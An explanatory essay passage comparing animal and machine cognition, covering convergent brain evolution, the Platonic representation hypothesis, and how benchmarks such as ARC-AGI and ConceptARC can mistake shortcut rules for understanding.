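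Part of the weakness came from the test's official setup, which discarded a model's reasoning after every move. A person would do badly under that condition too. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol improved when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense it when it grew too long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

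The models also improved. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, gives that model a score of 62.7 per cent on the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that it scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own setup. The title overstates the role of the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. GPT-6 Astra did well even on the standard setup, and letting GPT-5.6 Sol retain its reasoning had only tripled that model's low score.

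In November, GPT-6.2 Astra raised the standard score to 70.3 per cent and, with an adapted setup, became the first model to reach 100 per cent (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The gap of almost 30 points suggests that the remaining difficulty is largely in remembering and organising what the model has found out. Whether this counts as a weakness of the model depends on whether its memory is part of it. We usually consider a person's memory, but not their notebook, part of the person.

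The critic Gary Marcus granted that GPT-6 Astra seemed to be a genuine advance. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he said the key question was how robust its abilities were. He expected it to do best where answers can be verified, and suspected it would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. His expectation agrees with Karpathy's explanation of why abilities are uneven.

The evolutionary argument needs to predict future changes. Otherwise, a supporter could blame every remaining weakness on old pressures and credit every improvement to new ones, and no result would count against the argument. If training pressures determine a machine's profile of abilities, abilities with checkable answers should improve before equally complex abilities without them. If both kinds improved at the same rate, that would be evidence for a more general capacity.

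Models still have weaknesses. Users were reporting failures in GPT-6.2 Astra when it reached 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). *PotARCin* (2026), a more systematic study, tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids. The models had to use the same rule in several ways. They did much worse when they had to succeed in all of these ways than when they only had to produce the right grid, although the puzzles were public and the models had probably seen similar material in training.

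Some of that drop is arithmetic. A model that passes each of five unrelated tests 90 per cent of the time will pass all five only about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). *PotARCin* reports this kind of baseline alongside its results. Most of the models also had little time to reason. Even so, a person who has grasped a rule can usually both apply it and spot a mistake in someone else's answer, so a high score on one format may exaggerate how flexibly a model can use what it has worked out.

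*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose differently from people when they could set their own learning goals. A plausible explanation is that most training gives a model its tasks, so it has had little need to decide what to learn next. To test this, we would need to train a model to set its own goals.

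### What corresponds to a model's weights?

The comparison with nutcrackers treats training as being like evolution, an analogy the AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) responds to a forecast that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead, as human abilities did after a long period of slow evolution. Pope argues that the human leap had a cause that is missing from AI training.

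Each animal learns during its life, but most of what it has learned disappears when it dies. Natural selection then slightly changes the mix of genes in the species. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step in the same time. Once people could pass on knowledge through culture, much less of this learning was lost. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

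AI developers put most of their computing power into one long training run, rather than training billions of short-lived learners and throwing away what they have learned. On Pope's view, this makes gradient descent more like the learning an animal does during its life than like evolution. In this comparison, a model's weights correspond to the connections between an animal's neurons, its architecture and learning rule to what the genes provide, and its training text to culture.

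Griffiths makes the other comparison, treating evolution as the human equivalent of pretraining. One point in its favour is that a model usually loses what it learns in a conversation once the conversation ends, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. But neither comparison fits completely, because training has to supply the equivalent of both inheritance and learning.

Pope's rule is that an evolutionary result is not evidence about AI once we know that AI lacks the mechanism behind it. The cipher predictions satisfy this rule because McCoy and colleagues derived them from the training objective and the statistics of text, not from research on nutcrackers.

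Pope's argument does affect what we can conclude from the cipher results about kinds of mind. If weights are like learned connections, doing better with a shift of 13 may be an effect of practice rather than something like a species difference. A person who had decoded messages with that shift for years would also be faster at it, and we wouldn't say they had a different kind of mind. GPT-4 seemed so unlike a person because its skill with 13 hardly transferred to 12, whereas someone who decodes by counting letters can use any shift. By 2024, o1 had largely closed that gap for ordinary sentences.

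## Whether evolution and training converge on the same solutions

o1 became more like a careful person at ciphers, possibly because there are few ways to decode every shift reliably. If most problems are like this, systems with different histories will keep arriving at the same solutions. There would then be far fewer workable minds than conceivable ones, which would make the first view hard to defend.

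Biologists call independent arrival at similar solutions convergence. Animals provide the cleanest evidence of it, because a crow can't copy a chimpanzee's brain.

### The circuits of birds and mammals

The last common ancestor of birds and mammals was a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago. Mammals have since evolved the neocortex, a folded sheet with six layers of neurons. Birds have no such sheet, and their neurons form clusters without obvious layers. Even so, ravens plan ahead, crows use tools, and cockatoos have learned to open secured bins. These abilities contradict the view, common among anatomists for much of the twentieth century, that the lack of a layered sheet was a sign that birds act mainly on reflex.

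Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* describes a long dispute about the origin of the brain circuits behind bird intelligence. In the 1960s Harvey Karten traced the connections in pigeon brains and found circuits like those in the mammalian neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from their common ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and found that the bird circuits and the neocortex grow from different parts of the developing brain, so he concluded that they had evolved separately.

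The circuit has three groups of neurons. The first receives sensory information from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and passes signals to the second. The second combines them, and the third sends the result to other parts of the brain. The best-studied version in birds is in a region called the dorsal ventricular ridge.

Two studies in *Science* in February 2025 combined Karten's approach with Puelles's. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, compared chicks, mice and geckos. They injected chick embryos at three stages with a chemical that enters the DNA of dividing cells, which marks neurons born around that time, and later checked where the marked neurons had settled. They also measured which genes were active in individual cells, and mapped 84 of these genes across more than 900,000 cells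 in slices of chick brain.

The circuits turned out to develop quite differently:

- **Order.** In the chick's ridge, the neurons that receive sensory input are born first. In the mouse, other neurons come before them. The last neurons born in the mouse become the ones that combine signals, but the last ones in the chick's ridge don't join the circuit at all.
- **Place.** The excitatory neurons of the neocortex, which pass signals on, come from the upper part of the pallium, the roof of the embryo's forebrain. Those of the chick's ridge come from a lower part, which in mammals mostly produces the amygdala and a region that handles smell.
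- **Cell type.** No group of early excitatory neurons in the chick had the combination of active genes that is typical of a cell type in the mouse's cortex. Inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, were much more alike in the two species.

The gecko has both patterns. Its upper circuit forms in the mammalian order and its lower one in the order of the chick's ridge.

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits evolved separately and became alike. Their argument assumes that a circuit would develop the same way in each species that inherited it. Some biologists disagree, and regard cells with the same active genes as inherited from a common ancestor wherever they form in the embryo. Earlier work with the same technique supports the assumption. It showed that the cerebellum, another part of the brain, develops in a tightly conserved order across species, so the technique can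 detect shared inheritance.

*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025) compared a catalogue of cell types in the chicken's pallium with similar catalogues for mice and reptiles. It also found that most inhibitory neurons were shared and that many excitatory ones had diverged. But the excitatory neurons of the hippocampus, which is important for memory, had changed little. Certain neurons outside the hippocampus resembled those in the deep layers of the neocortex, and Zaremba said in Heidelberg University's *Complex Evolution* (2025) that the two probably have a common origin. Within the chicken's brain, neurons from two distant parts of the embryo became more alike as they matured, so a neuron's birthplace alone is a risky guide to its evolutionary ancestry.

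Marco Grillo, who worked on the first study, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats in Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025). Birds and bats evolved flight separately, but the wings of both evolved from an inherited forelimb. Similarly, birds and mammals both started with a pallium, much the same inhibitory neurons and, according to a third study that Quanta Magazine describes, some of the same stretches of DNA for controlling development. Because they started with so much in common, it is less surprising that they evolved similar circuits.

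Rueda-Alaña and colleagues looked for a deeper reason by simulating the growing circuits as networks with random connections, adding neurons on each species' timetable. Swapping the timetables of different regions generally lowered a measure of the network's structure in both mice and chicks. They suggest that similar demands shaped both. The result is only suggestive, because the model leaves out most of the real wiring.

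Maria Tosches, who studies the evolution of vertebrate brains, told Quanta Magazine that there are "limited degrees of freedom" for making an intelligent brain, "at least within vertebrates". She called the situation in animals without backbones a wild west. We need to look at animals much more distantly related to us to find out whether the limits come from the problem of making an intelligent brain or from vertebrate ancestry.

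### Memory in jays and cuttlefish

Cuttlefish have no hippocampus, and their ancestors separated from ours more than 550 million years ago. Yet they share an ability with scrub jays, birds of the crow family that hide food and come back for it.

*Time in mind* (Pendleton and Clayton, 2026) describes a 1998 experiment in which Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let jays hide wax worms, which jays prefer, and peanuts, which last longer. Birds that had learned that worms rot looked for worms four hours after hiding the food, but most of them looked for peanuts after 124 hours. Birds that had only ever found fresh worms looked for worms after both delays. The researchers removed all the food before the birds searched, so the jays couldn't rely on smell and had to remember what they had hidden, where, and how long ago.

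Later experiments suggest that this isn't a fixed rule about worms. Some jays hid crickets and learned only afterwards that crickets spoil within three days. They then avoided the places where they had hidden the crickets. In another experiment, birds had spent nights in two rooms and were given breakfast in only one. When they unexpectedly could store food one evening, they put about 16 items in the room without breakfast and about five in the other.

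In *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish*, Schnell, Clayton and colleagues (2021) gave cuttlefish a similar problem. Each animal could have its favourite food again only after three hours, but could have a less preferred food after one. The foods were in new places every day. To choose well at the second meal, a cuttlefish had to remember what it had eaten that day, where, and how long ago. Six young adults and six old ones did about equally well, and the old ones reached the required standard sooner.

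The researchers call the ability episodic-like memory. In people, episodic memory also includes the experience of reliving an event, which nobody knows how to test in a cuttlefish.

Pendleton and Clayton separate convergence, in which similar pressures produce similar abilities, from independent evolution under different pressures. They think corvids (the crow family) and apes are good examples of convergence, since both live in complicated social groups and look for food that varies with time and place. Cuttlefish mostly live alone, so Pendleton and Clayton doubt that their memory evolved for all the same reasons. This makes cuttlefish a more awkward case for the first view, which predicts that similar pressures produce similar minds. If different pressures produce the same ability, it may be one that any successful forager needs.

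However, the evidence is narrow. Jays and cuttlefish passed tests that researchers built around one human ability, and such tests can't show how else the two animals differ. Animals can also succeed in ways researchers didn't intend. In a 2011 study, *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task*, the apes found rewards by associating them with locations, without combining what, where and when, so being closely related to humans evidently doesn't guarantee a human-like solution.

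### One design or several

Do these animals achieve the same thing by different means, or by the same means in different materials? The first would be an example of multiple realisability. The philosophers Polger and Shapiro, in *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, think that people find examples too easily, because almost any two things differ in some way. They propose four conditions:

1. One science or model classes the two things as the same kind.
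2. Another classes them as different kinds.
3. The features that make them different in the second classification are among those that make them the same in the first.
4. The difference is more than the ordinary variation within a kind.

The third condition, which is the hardest to follow and the most important, requires the two things to differ in how they do the job. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* explains it with Shapiro's corkscrews. A waiter's corkscrew and a winged one count as two realisations of a corkscrew because they use different mechanical principles, while a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one don't, because they differ in material but pull corks in the same way. The fourth condition excludes trivial differences. In *On Multiple Realization* (2017), a post on the Blog of the APA, Polger and Shapiro point out that an analogue watch with a slightly longer minute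 hand isn't a new way of being a watch.

If the circuit works because of how its three stations are arranged, and any neurons that pass on signals in roughly the right way will serve, then the bird and the mouse have one design. Their different cells are like steel and aluminium. But if the circuit depends on the particular way the chick's neurons transform signals, the two brains may be like the two mechanical types of corkscrew.

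We can't decide between these possibilities from the 2025 studies, because a list of active genes doesn't show what a neuron computes. The first seems more likely at present. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues note that the stations share some electrical properties as well as their connections. Zaremba similarly told Quanta Magazine that "you can build the same circuits from different cell types."

Cuttlefish look like better candidates for multiple realisation, but even they are uncertain. They have a vertical lobe instead of a hippocampus, and Schnell and colleagues report that the two have similar connections and functions. Natural selection may have produced the same design for memory twice if the resemblance is close, but if it is loose, the memories may differ too much to count as the same psychological kind, and the case would fail the first condition.

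Polger and Shapiro conclude that many supposed examples of multiple realization from convergent evolution do not meet their conditions for it, though they accept that some may. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* accepts those conditions but argues that living things meet them more often than Polger and Shapiro think.

The first view faces a problem whether or not birds and mammals share a design. If they share one, evolution found the same mechanism twice, and there may be few mechanisms to find. If they have different designs for the same ability, there are several mechanisms, but they don't lead to different abilities. The first view is strongest where both the abilities and the mechanisms differ.

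### Barton and Barrett on animal intelligence

Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, think this is the usual situation. They object to the common claim that general intelligence has evolved repeatedly, in apes, crows, dolphins and octopuses. In their view, researchers reach this conclusion by starting with a list of human abilities, such as planning and self-control, and looking for lesser degrees of them in other species. The description of crows as "feathered apes" reflects this habit of measuring other animals against primates.

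Barton and Barrett mainly argue that thinking can't be separated from sensing and moving. In primates, for example, connections from the visual system spread through much of the cortex, including areas that take part in working memory and processing numbers, so there is no obvious boundary between seeing and thinking. Researchers often treat an animal's eyes and limbs as equipment that feeds a central computer, and try to correct for differences in the equipment so that they can compare the computers. Barton and Barrett object that brains aren't organised this way.

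They also describe experiments in which changes to the body affect abilities that seem mental. In one well-known test, an infant watches someone hide a toy in a new place and often reaches for the old one. Psychologists usually treat this as a test of whether the infant understands that hidden objects still exist. But a baby who fails can pass if researchers stand it up or attach weights to its arms at a certain point in the test. These physical changes shouldn't affect the result if the test measured only whether the baby has that concept.

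Octopuses are a vivid example. Most of their neurons are in their arms, which can taste what they touch and keep exploring even after being severed. Barton and Barrett think it makes little sense to ask how much human-style executive control such an animal has. We can call its behaviour intelligent, but we shouldn't assume that the process behind it is like ours.

Barton and Barrett challenge the second view, which treats intelligence as a capacity like speed. They argue that speed is a real property that we can measure in any vehicle, whereas intelligence is an abstraction from ideas about human thinking. Legg and Hutter tried to avoid depending on those ideas with their formula, but its scores depend on the choice of reference machine.

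Barton and Barrett's argument works better against general intelligence than against the convergence of particular abilities. A jay finds food with wings and a beak, while a cuttlefish uses tentacles, but both have to take account of how long ago something happened. The task has the same structure even if each animal solves it in its own way. Barton and Barrett agree that animals share problems, such as putting actions in a useful order, and that behaviour converges. They also point to a convergence in anatomy. Vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods evolved complex, centralised brains separately, and all three groups include animals that move in complex ways.

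This convergence among animals may not extend to machines. If complex brains evolved to control complex movement, animals may be alike because they all have to move their bodies, a problem language models don't have.

### Success in our own lineage and in others

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012) explain in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* why we can't infer, as people sometimes do, that intelligence must be easy to produce because evolution, which has no foresight, produced it in us. Suppose intelligent life arises on only one planet in a trillion. Everyone able to wonder about it will live on one of those planets and will find an unbroken run of successes in their ancestry, however unlikely each step was. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect, because the conditions for making an observation determine what the observer finds.

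Other lineages are more informative than our own. We could have existed and asked this question even if crows couldn't plan for future meals, so our existence didn't guarantee that they could.

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose complex cognition is either easy to evolve, so that one suitable lineage in ten develops it, or hard, so that one in a thousand does. Suppose also that biologists examine 20 lineages other than our own, and that we treat each as an independent trial.

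| What we observe | Probability if easy | Probability if hard | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our own lineage succeeded | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Exactly two of the other 20 succeeded | 0.285 | 0.00019 | Easy, by about 1,500 to 1 |
| None of the other 20 succeeded | 0.12 | 0.98 | Hard, by about 8 to 1 |

Both probabilities in the first row are 1 because we consider only worlds with an observer. The second row uses the binomial formula. With a chance of one in ten, for example, the probability is 190 × 0.1² × 0.9¹⁸, where 190 is the number of ways to choose two lineages from 20.

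Someone who accepts the self-indication assumption would fill in the first row differently. Under this principle, which Shulman and Bostrom discuss, our own existence favours hypotheses that imply more observers, so it counts as evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

The larger difficulty is that real lineages aren't separate trials. Birds and mammals both inherited a pallium, so we can't learn from their success how hard it was to evolve one. We can learn about more of the path to intelligence from cuttlefish, because their lineage split from ours earlier. But they also inherited neurons, and every animal inherited complex cells. If one of those was the improbable step, it happened before the lineages split, and all the later successes depend on it.

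Crows and cuttlefish remember and plan, which supports the claim that memory and planning are fairly easy to evolve once neurons exist. But only our lineage has produced science, so the evidence from other animals leaves open whether the remaining steps to human intelligence are also easy to evolve.

Intelligence could evolve easily and still come in many kinds, since evolution is more likely to find a workable design when there are many of them. To find out whether there are few kinds or many, we have to compare the solutions themselves, which researchers can do more thoroughly with machines than with animals.

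### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*Evolution of Brains and Computers* (Solé and Seoane, 2022) describes similarities between brains and artificial networks. Some cells in the eye respond to edges, where light changes to dark. Further along, neurons respond to bars at particular angles, and later areas combine these into shapes. Networks trained to recognise photographs often develop a similar sequence, and their units can respond to pictures in ways that match the activity of real neurons. Solé and Seoane suggest that both may be picking up the structure of the images. Edges are among the simplest and most noticeable features of natural scenes, so any system that sees will benefit from detecting them.

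*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues, argues that neural networks with different designs, data and training objectives are coming to represent the world in the same way, and that the similarity increases as networks become more capable. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. On this view, images and text are like shadows of one reality, and a network that learns enough from either will recover the same underlying structure.

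A representation here is the list of numbers that a network produces inside itself when it receives an input. We can't compare two networks' lists number by number, since the 50th number in one has no particular connection to the 50th in the other. Huh and colleagues instead compare which inputs each network treats as similar. Their method works like this:

1. Give both networks the same set of items. If one takes images and the other takes text, use pictures and their captions.
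2. For each item, find the few other items whose lists are closest to its own in the first network.
3. Do the same in the second network.
4. Count how many of these neighbours the networks have in common, and average the result over all the items.

Suppose we look for two neighbours. For a picture of a dog, one network picks the wolf and the cat, while the other picks the wolf and the sheep. They agree on one of the two, so the score for the dog is 0.5. Identical arrangements would score 1.

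Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that the ones that did well on more tasks were more like one another, while the weak ones varied more. They then compared vision networks with language models that had learned only from text, and found that better language models were more similar to the vision networks.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect neural networks to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger networks are more likely to find the best one. Networks also tend to favour simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. The first reason is the most relevant to the space of possible minds, because it implies that generality makes minds alike, though systems that do only one thing could still be arbitrarily strange.

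However, the highest score between language and vision was only about 0.16. With roughly a thousand items and ten neighbours for each, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance, so the similarity is real, but more than eight in ten neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest of the gap is noise or an important difference. They also acknowledge that pictures and text don't contain all the same information; no caption, for example, can fully convey what it is like to see a total solar eclipse.

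### Tests and criticisms

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha, Collin Zhang and colleagues tested the idea within language. They used models that turn a passage of text into a single list of numbers, and trained a program to translate one model's lists into another's without ever showing it the same passage in both forms. This is like matching two unlabelled maps of a country by the pattern of the towns, which works only if the patterns are alike. In the best cases, the translations had a similarity of 0.92 to the correct lists, on a scale where 1 means that two lists point in exactly the same direction.

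Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can score as more similar merely because they are larger. They estimated how high each score would be if the items in the two networks were matched at random, and corrected for this. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared, but the convergence in which items are close neighbours remained. Two networks may therefore both place dogs near wolves but differ in how far they place animals from vehicles.

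Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. A. Sophia Koepke, Daniil Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison between images and text with millions of items instead of about a thousand, and the scores fell substantially. This is because in a small collection, the nearest thing to a picture of a spaniel on a beach may be the only other dog, while in a large one the networks have to pick out the same few dogs from thousands. They found that the remaining agreement was mostly about broad subject matter, and that newer language models didn't continue the trend towards greater similarity with vision models.

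These results are compatible with a weaker hypothesis. Networks that learn from different kinds of data group things in partly similar ways. The similarity is greater than we would expect if every way of training led to a different grouping, but it falls far short of a single model of reality.

Comparisons with human brains have had similarly mixed results. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner (2025) broke down the activity of many vision networks into separate dimensions, or patterns of response across images. Some dimensions appeared in nearly all the networks and others in only one or a few. The shared dimensions best matched activity in people's visual cortex, as measured by brain scans. We should expect this if most solutions to seeing share a common core. But each network also had its own peculiarities, which researchers will miss if they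 look only for the best match to the brain.

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025), Florian Mahner, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues studied what the similarities consist of by comparing judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out. People relied mostly on meaning, such as whether something is an animal or a tool. The network's choices depended much more on visual properties such as shape and texture. So two systems can often choose the same odd one out for different reasons, just as a jay and a cuttlefish can pass the same memory test.

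### The independence problem

Convergence is evidence about the space of possible minds only if the systems reached their solutions independently. If two pupils write the same essay, we learn little about how many good essays are possible until we know whether one copied. Biologists face this problem when they try to rule out that two species inherited a trait from a common ancestor. The problem is worse for machines, because most of what machines learn from comes from people.

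Huh and colleagues found that a network can learn roughly how similar people find different colours, either from the pixels in photographs or from the way colour words occur in text. They present this as two routes to one structure, but neither route is independent of human vision. How similar two colours look depends partly on the eye. Humans have three types of colour-sensitive cell, while most birds have four and can see ultraviolet. A model trained only on text must have learned the human arrangement from human writers, and manufacturers design cameras to record three colours that suit our eyes.

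Photographs carry other traces of the people who took them. People photograph faces, pets and meals at eye level, usually with the subject near the middle. Josephine Raugel, Marc Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*. They trained the same kind of vision network on different sets of images, including ordinary photographs, satellite pictures and images of cells, and compared the networks with recordings of human brain activity. Larger networks and longer training increased the similarity, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts. But the kind of image also mattered, and the most brain-like networks were large ones trained on the photographs most typical of human life.

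That result allows two interpretations. The network may resemble us because it has copied a human selection of what is worth looking at, or because it has learned about the same surroundings, as a crow in the same street might. The second would be real convergence, though only between minds that live in similar places. A network trained on satellite pictures would then be like an animal from a different habitat, and on the first view, we should expect it to be different.

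Errors can help show whether a system copied a solution or discovered it independently. Correct answers are weak evidence of copying, because separate systems can reach them by learning about the same world. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence, particularly if nothing about the problem favours them. GPT-4's human-like errors about probability, for example, could come from human text, or they could be mistakes that any system with limited resources tends to make. Researchers would need to test whether systems that had never learned from people made them too.

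Language models aren't independent of one another, either. Companies train them on overlapping collections of text, often with nearly the same architecture, and sometimes use one model's output to train another. A program that translates between two of these models may rely on the common source of their data as much as on the structure of the world.

Engineers can also copy the brain without using any human data. Solé and Seoane attribute the similarities between brains and machines partly to shared constraints and partly to inspiration from neurobiology. The simple units in artificial networks, which respond when their total input is high enough, began as a simplified model of a neuron. Artificial networks that process images in stages, as the brain does, do so partly because engineers built the stages in.

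Knowledge of animal brains can also influence networks indirectly, through choices about how to train them. Rats have grid cells, neurons that each fire when the animal reaches any of several points forming a regular triangular pattern across the floor. In 2018 a team led by DeepMind trained networks to keep track of their position, and similar patterns appeared in some of their units. This seemed an excellent case of convergence, since the networks had learned from simulated movements rather than human writing. *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete, 2022) describes thousands of networks trained on the same problem, with many variations. Most learned to keep track of their position, but few developed grid cells. The patterns depended on particular ways of representing the correct position during training, and researchers who already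 knew about the rat's grid cells had chosen them.

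## How trained networks reach correct answers

The researchers who found grid cells in networks already knew what they were looking for. Expectations can also mislead people when a machine gets a sum right or solves a puzzle, because they may assume it did so roughly as a person would. We can test this assumption by changing the questions and seeing which answers change, or by looking at the numbers inside a network and altering some of them.

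### Clever Hans

In 1904 people in Germany hailed a horse called Clever Hans as the first thinking animal. He tapped a hoof to answer arithmetic questions, read a clock and identify the composer of a piece of music. He could do this even when his trainer was away, and an official study concluded that his abilities were genuine.

The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found the real explanation in 1907. Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer, or if he couldn't see the questioner's face. He had learned to stop tapping when people's expressions changed slightly. The questioners didn't know they were giving him these cues, and Pfungst couldn't hide them even when he tried.

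The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell tells this story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her December 2025 lecture at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. She argues that people who test AI should borrow methods from psychologists who study animals and infants, because those psychologists have long had to guard against seeing adult human abilities where there are none. The lecture's abstract, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, suggests that neglecting such methods may partly explain why systems with excellent test scores still fail in practice in ways people would not.

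Pfungst succeeded because he found questions that a horse that could calculate would answer differently from one that could only read faces. When the questioner knew the answer and stood in view, both would tap the right number of times, so thousands more such questions would not have helped. Many AI benchmarks have this weakness, since every method that produces the right answers gets the same score.

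Psychologists can take years to work out which of two explanations is right. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched a wooden circle with eyes trying to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. The babies nearly always reached for the triangle, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer helpful characters. In 2012 another group noticed that the circle bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helpful scene. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, the babies preferred the square. The first group answered with new experiments in 2015, and in 2024 a study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell says this sort of exchange is rare in AI research.

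Melanie Mitchell and Martha Lewis tested GPT-3 and later GPT models on letter analogies in invented alphabets, which had some letters in a different order or used symbols instead. With the ordinary alphabet, GPT-3 had done about as well as people, or better, on analogies such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" With the invented alphabets, people did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse. The models' original scores must have depended partly on familiarity with the ordinary alphabet.

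### Right answers from unintended rules

Mitchell's group went further with ConceptARC, a set of 480 coloured-grid puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1, but simpler. Each is about one of 16 basic concepts, such as inside and outside. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for both the finished grid and the rule behind it. They compared these with the grids and rules that people had given in an earlier study, and judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

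In one puzzle, the solver sees a row of colours and has to give the middle one. A person stated that rule. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them in ascending order and return the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and happened to give the right answer. Colours can be sorted this way only because the models received each one as a number, such as 1 for blue and 7 for orange. The numbers were meant to be arbitrary labels, but the models sometimes sorted them by size.

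| | Correct grids from numbers | Correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids from images | Intended rule from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| People | not tested | about 7% (from images) | 73% | not comparable |

The models could write and run programs in these tests. Judging by accuracy scores alone, o3 had slightly more of the ability than people had. The stated rules suggest that it had less, because more of its correct answers came from patterns the designers hadn't intended. With images, accuracy scores alone would understate the models' ability. All three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid, partly because they had trouble working out the grid's size from a picture.

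The gap between 27 per cent and 7 per cent is less certain than it looks, because for about 19 per cent of people's correct answers the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those answers had relied on unintended rules, the human figure would be about 26 per cent. That is unlikely, and the content of the rules is further evidence of a difference. People's rules more often mentioned objects and shapes, while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and values.

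People also saw colours, while the models received numbers. Numbers have an order, so the models could use a pattern that people couldn't, such as 7 being greater than 1. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use some of the same shortcuts if they had to work from numbers, but nobody has tested this. The study therefore gives good evidence that we can't tell from accuracy which rule a solver used, but weaker evidence that the models would think differently from people who had the same information.

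Many rules will fit a few examples, so an unintended rule may still be a good one. We need new cases to find out how far a rule works. For *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best of the freely downloadable models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 per cent.

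If the model had the same 63 per cent chance on every grid, it would solve all ten in only about 1 per cent of the puzzles (0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.01). The actual figure was higher, which suggests that the model found a reliable rule for some puzzles and a partial rule, or none, for others. Some failures may come from having too few examples. A much smaller network, which the researchers trained from scratch, solved all ten grids in 2 per cent of the puzzles when it had three examples of each, and in 58 per cent when it had 24.

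Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations. A network calculates in successive stages, or layers. In the later layers of Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, tended to have similar representations, even if they looked quite different. The model's grouping matched these operations better than it matched the 16 concepts, so it had apparently formed abstractions, but not mainly the ones the designers had in mind. However, a network can contain a pattern without using it. To find out whether the network uses a pattern, researchers have to change it and see whether the answers change.

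### Addition on a clock

The most thorough studies of how trained networks reach correct answers use networks that learn a very small task, such as modular addition. This is addition that wraps round, as on a clock, where 7 hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock. One way to calculate this is to add 8 and 7 to get 15, then subtract 12. Another is to use angles. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. They add up to 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, and 90 degrees is 3 o'clock.

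Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a small network had learned to use angles. They trained it to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, using 30 per cent of the possible pairs. Nobody told it about circles. The calculation they found inside it has three steps:

1. The network turns each number into a position on a circle, which it represents by the sine and cosine of an angle.
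2. It combines the two positions to get the position of their sum, using rules from trigonometry such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. It gives each possible answer a score, which is the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The highest score wins.

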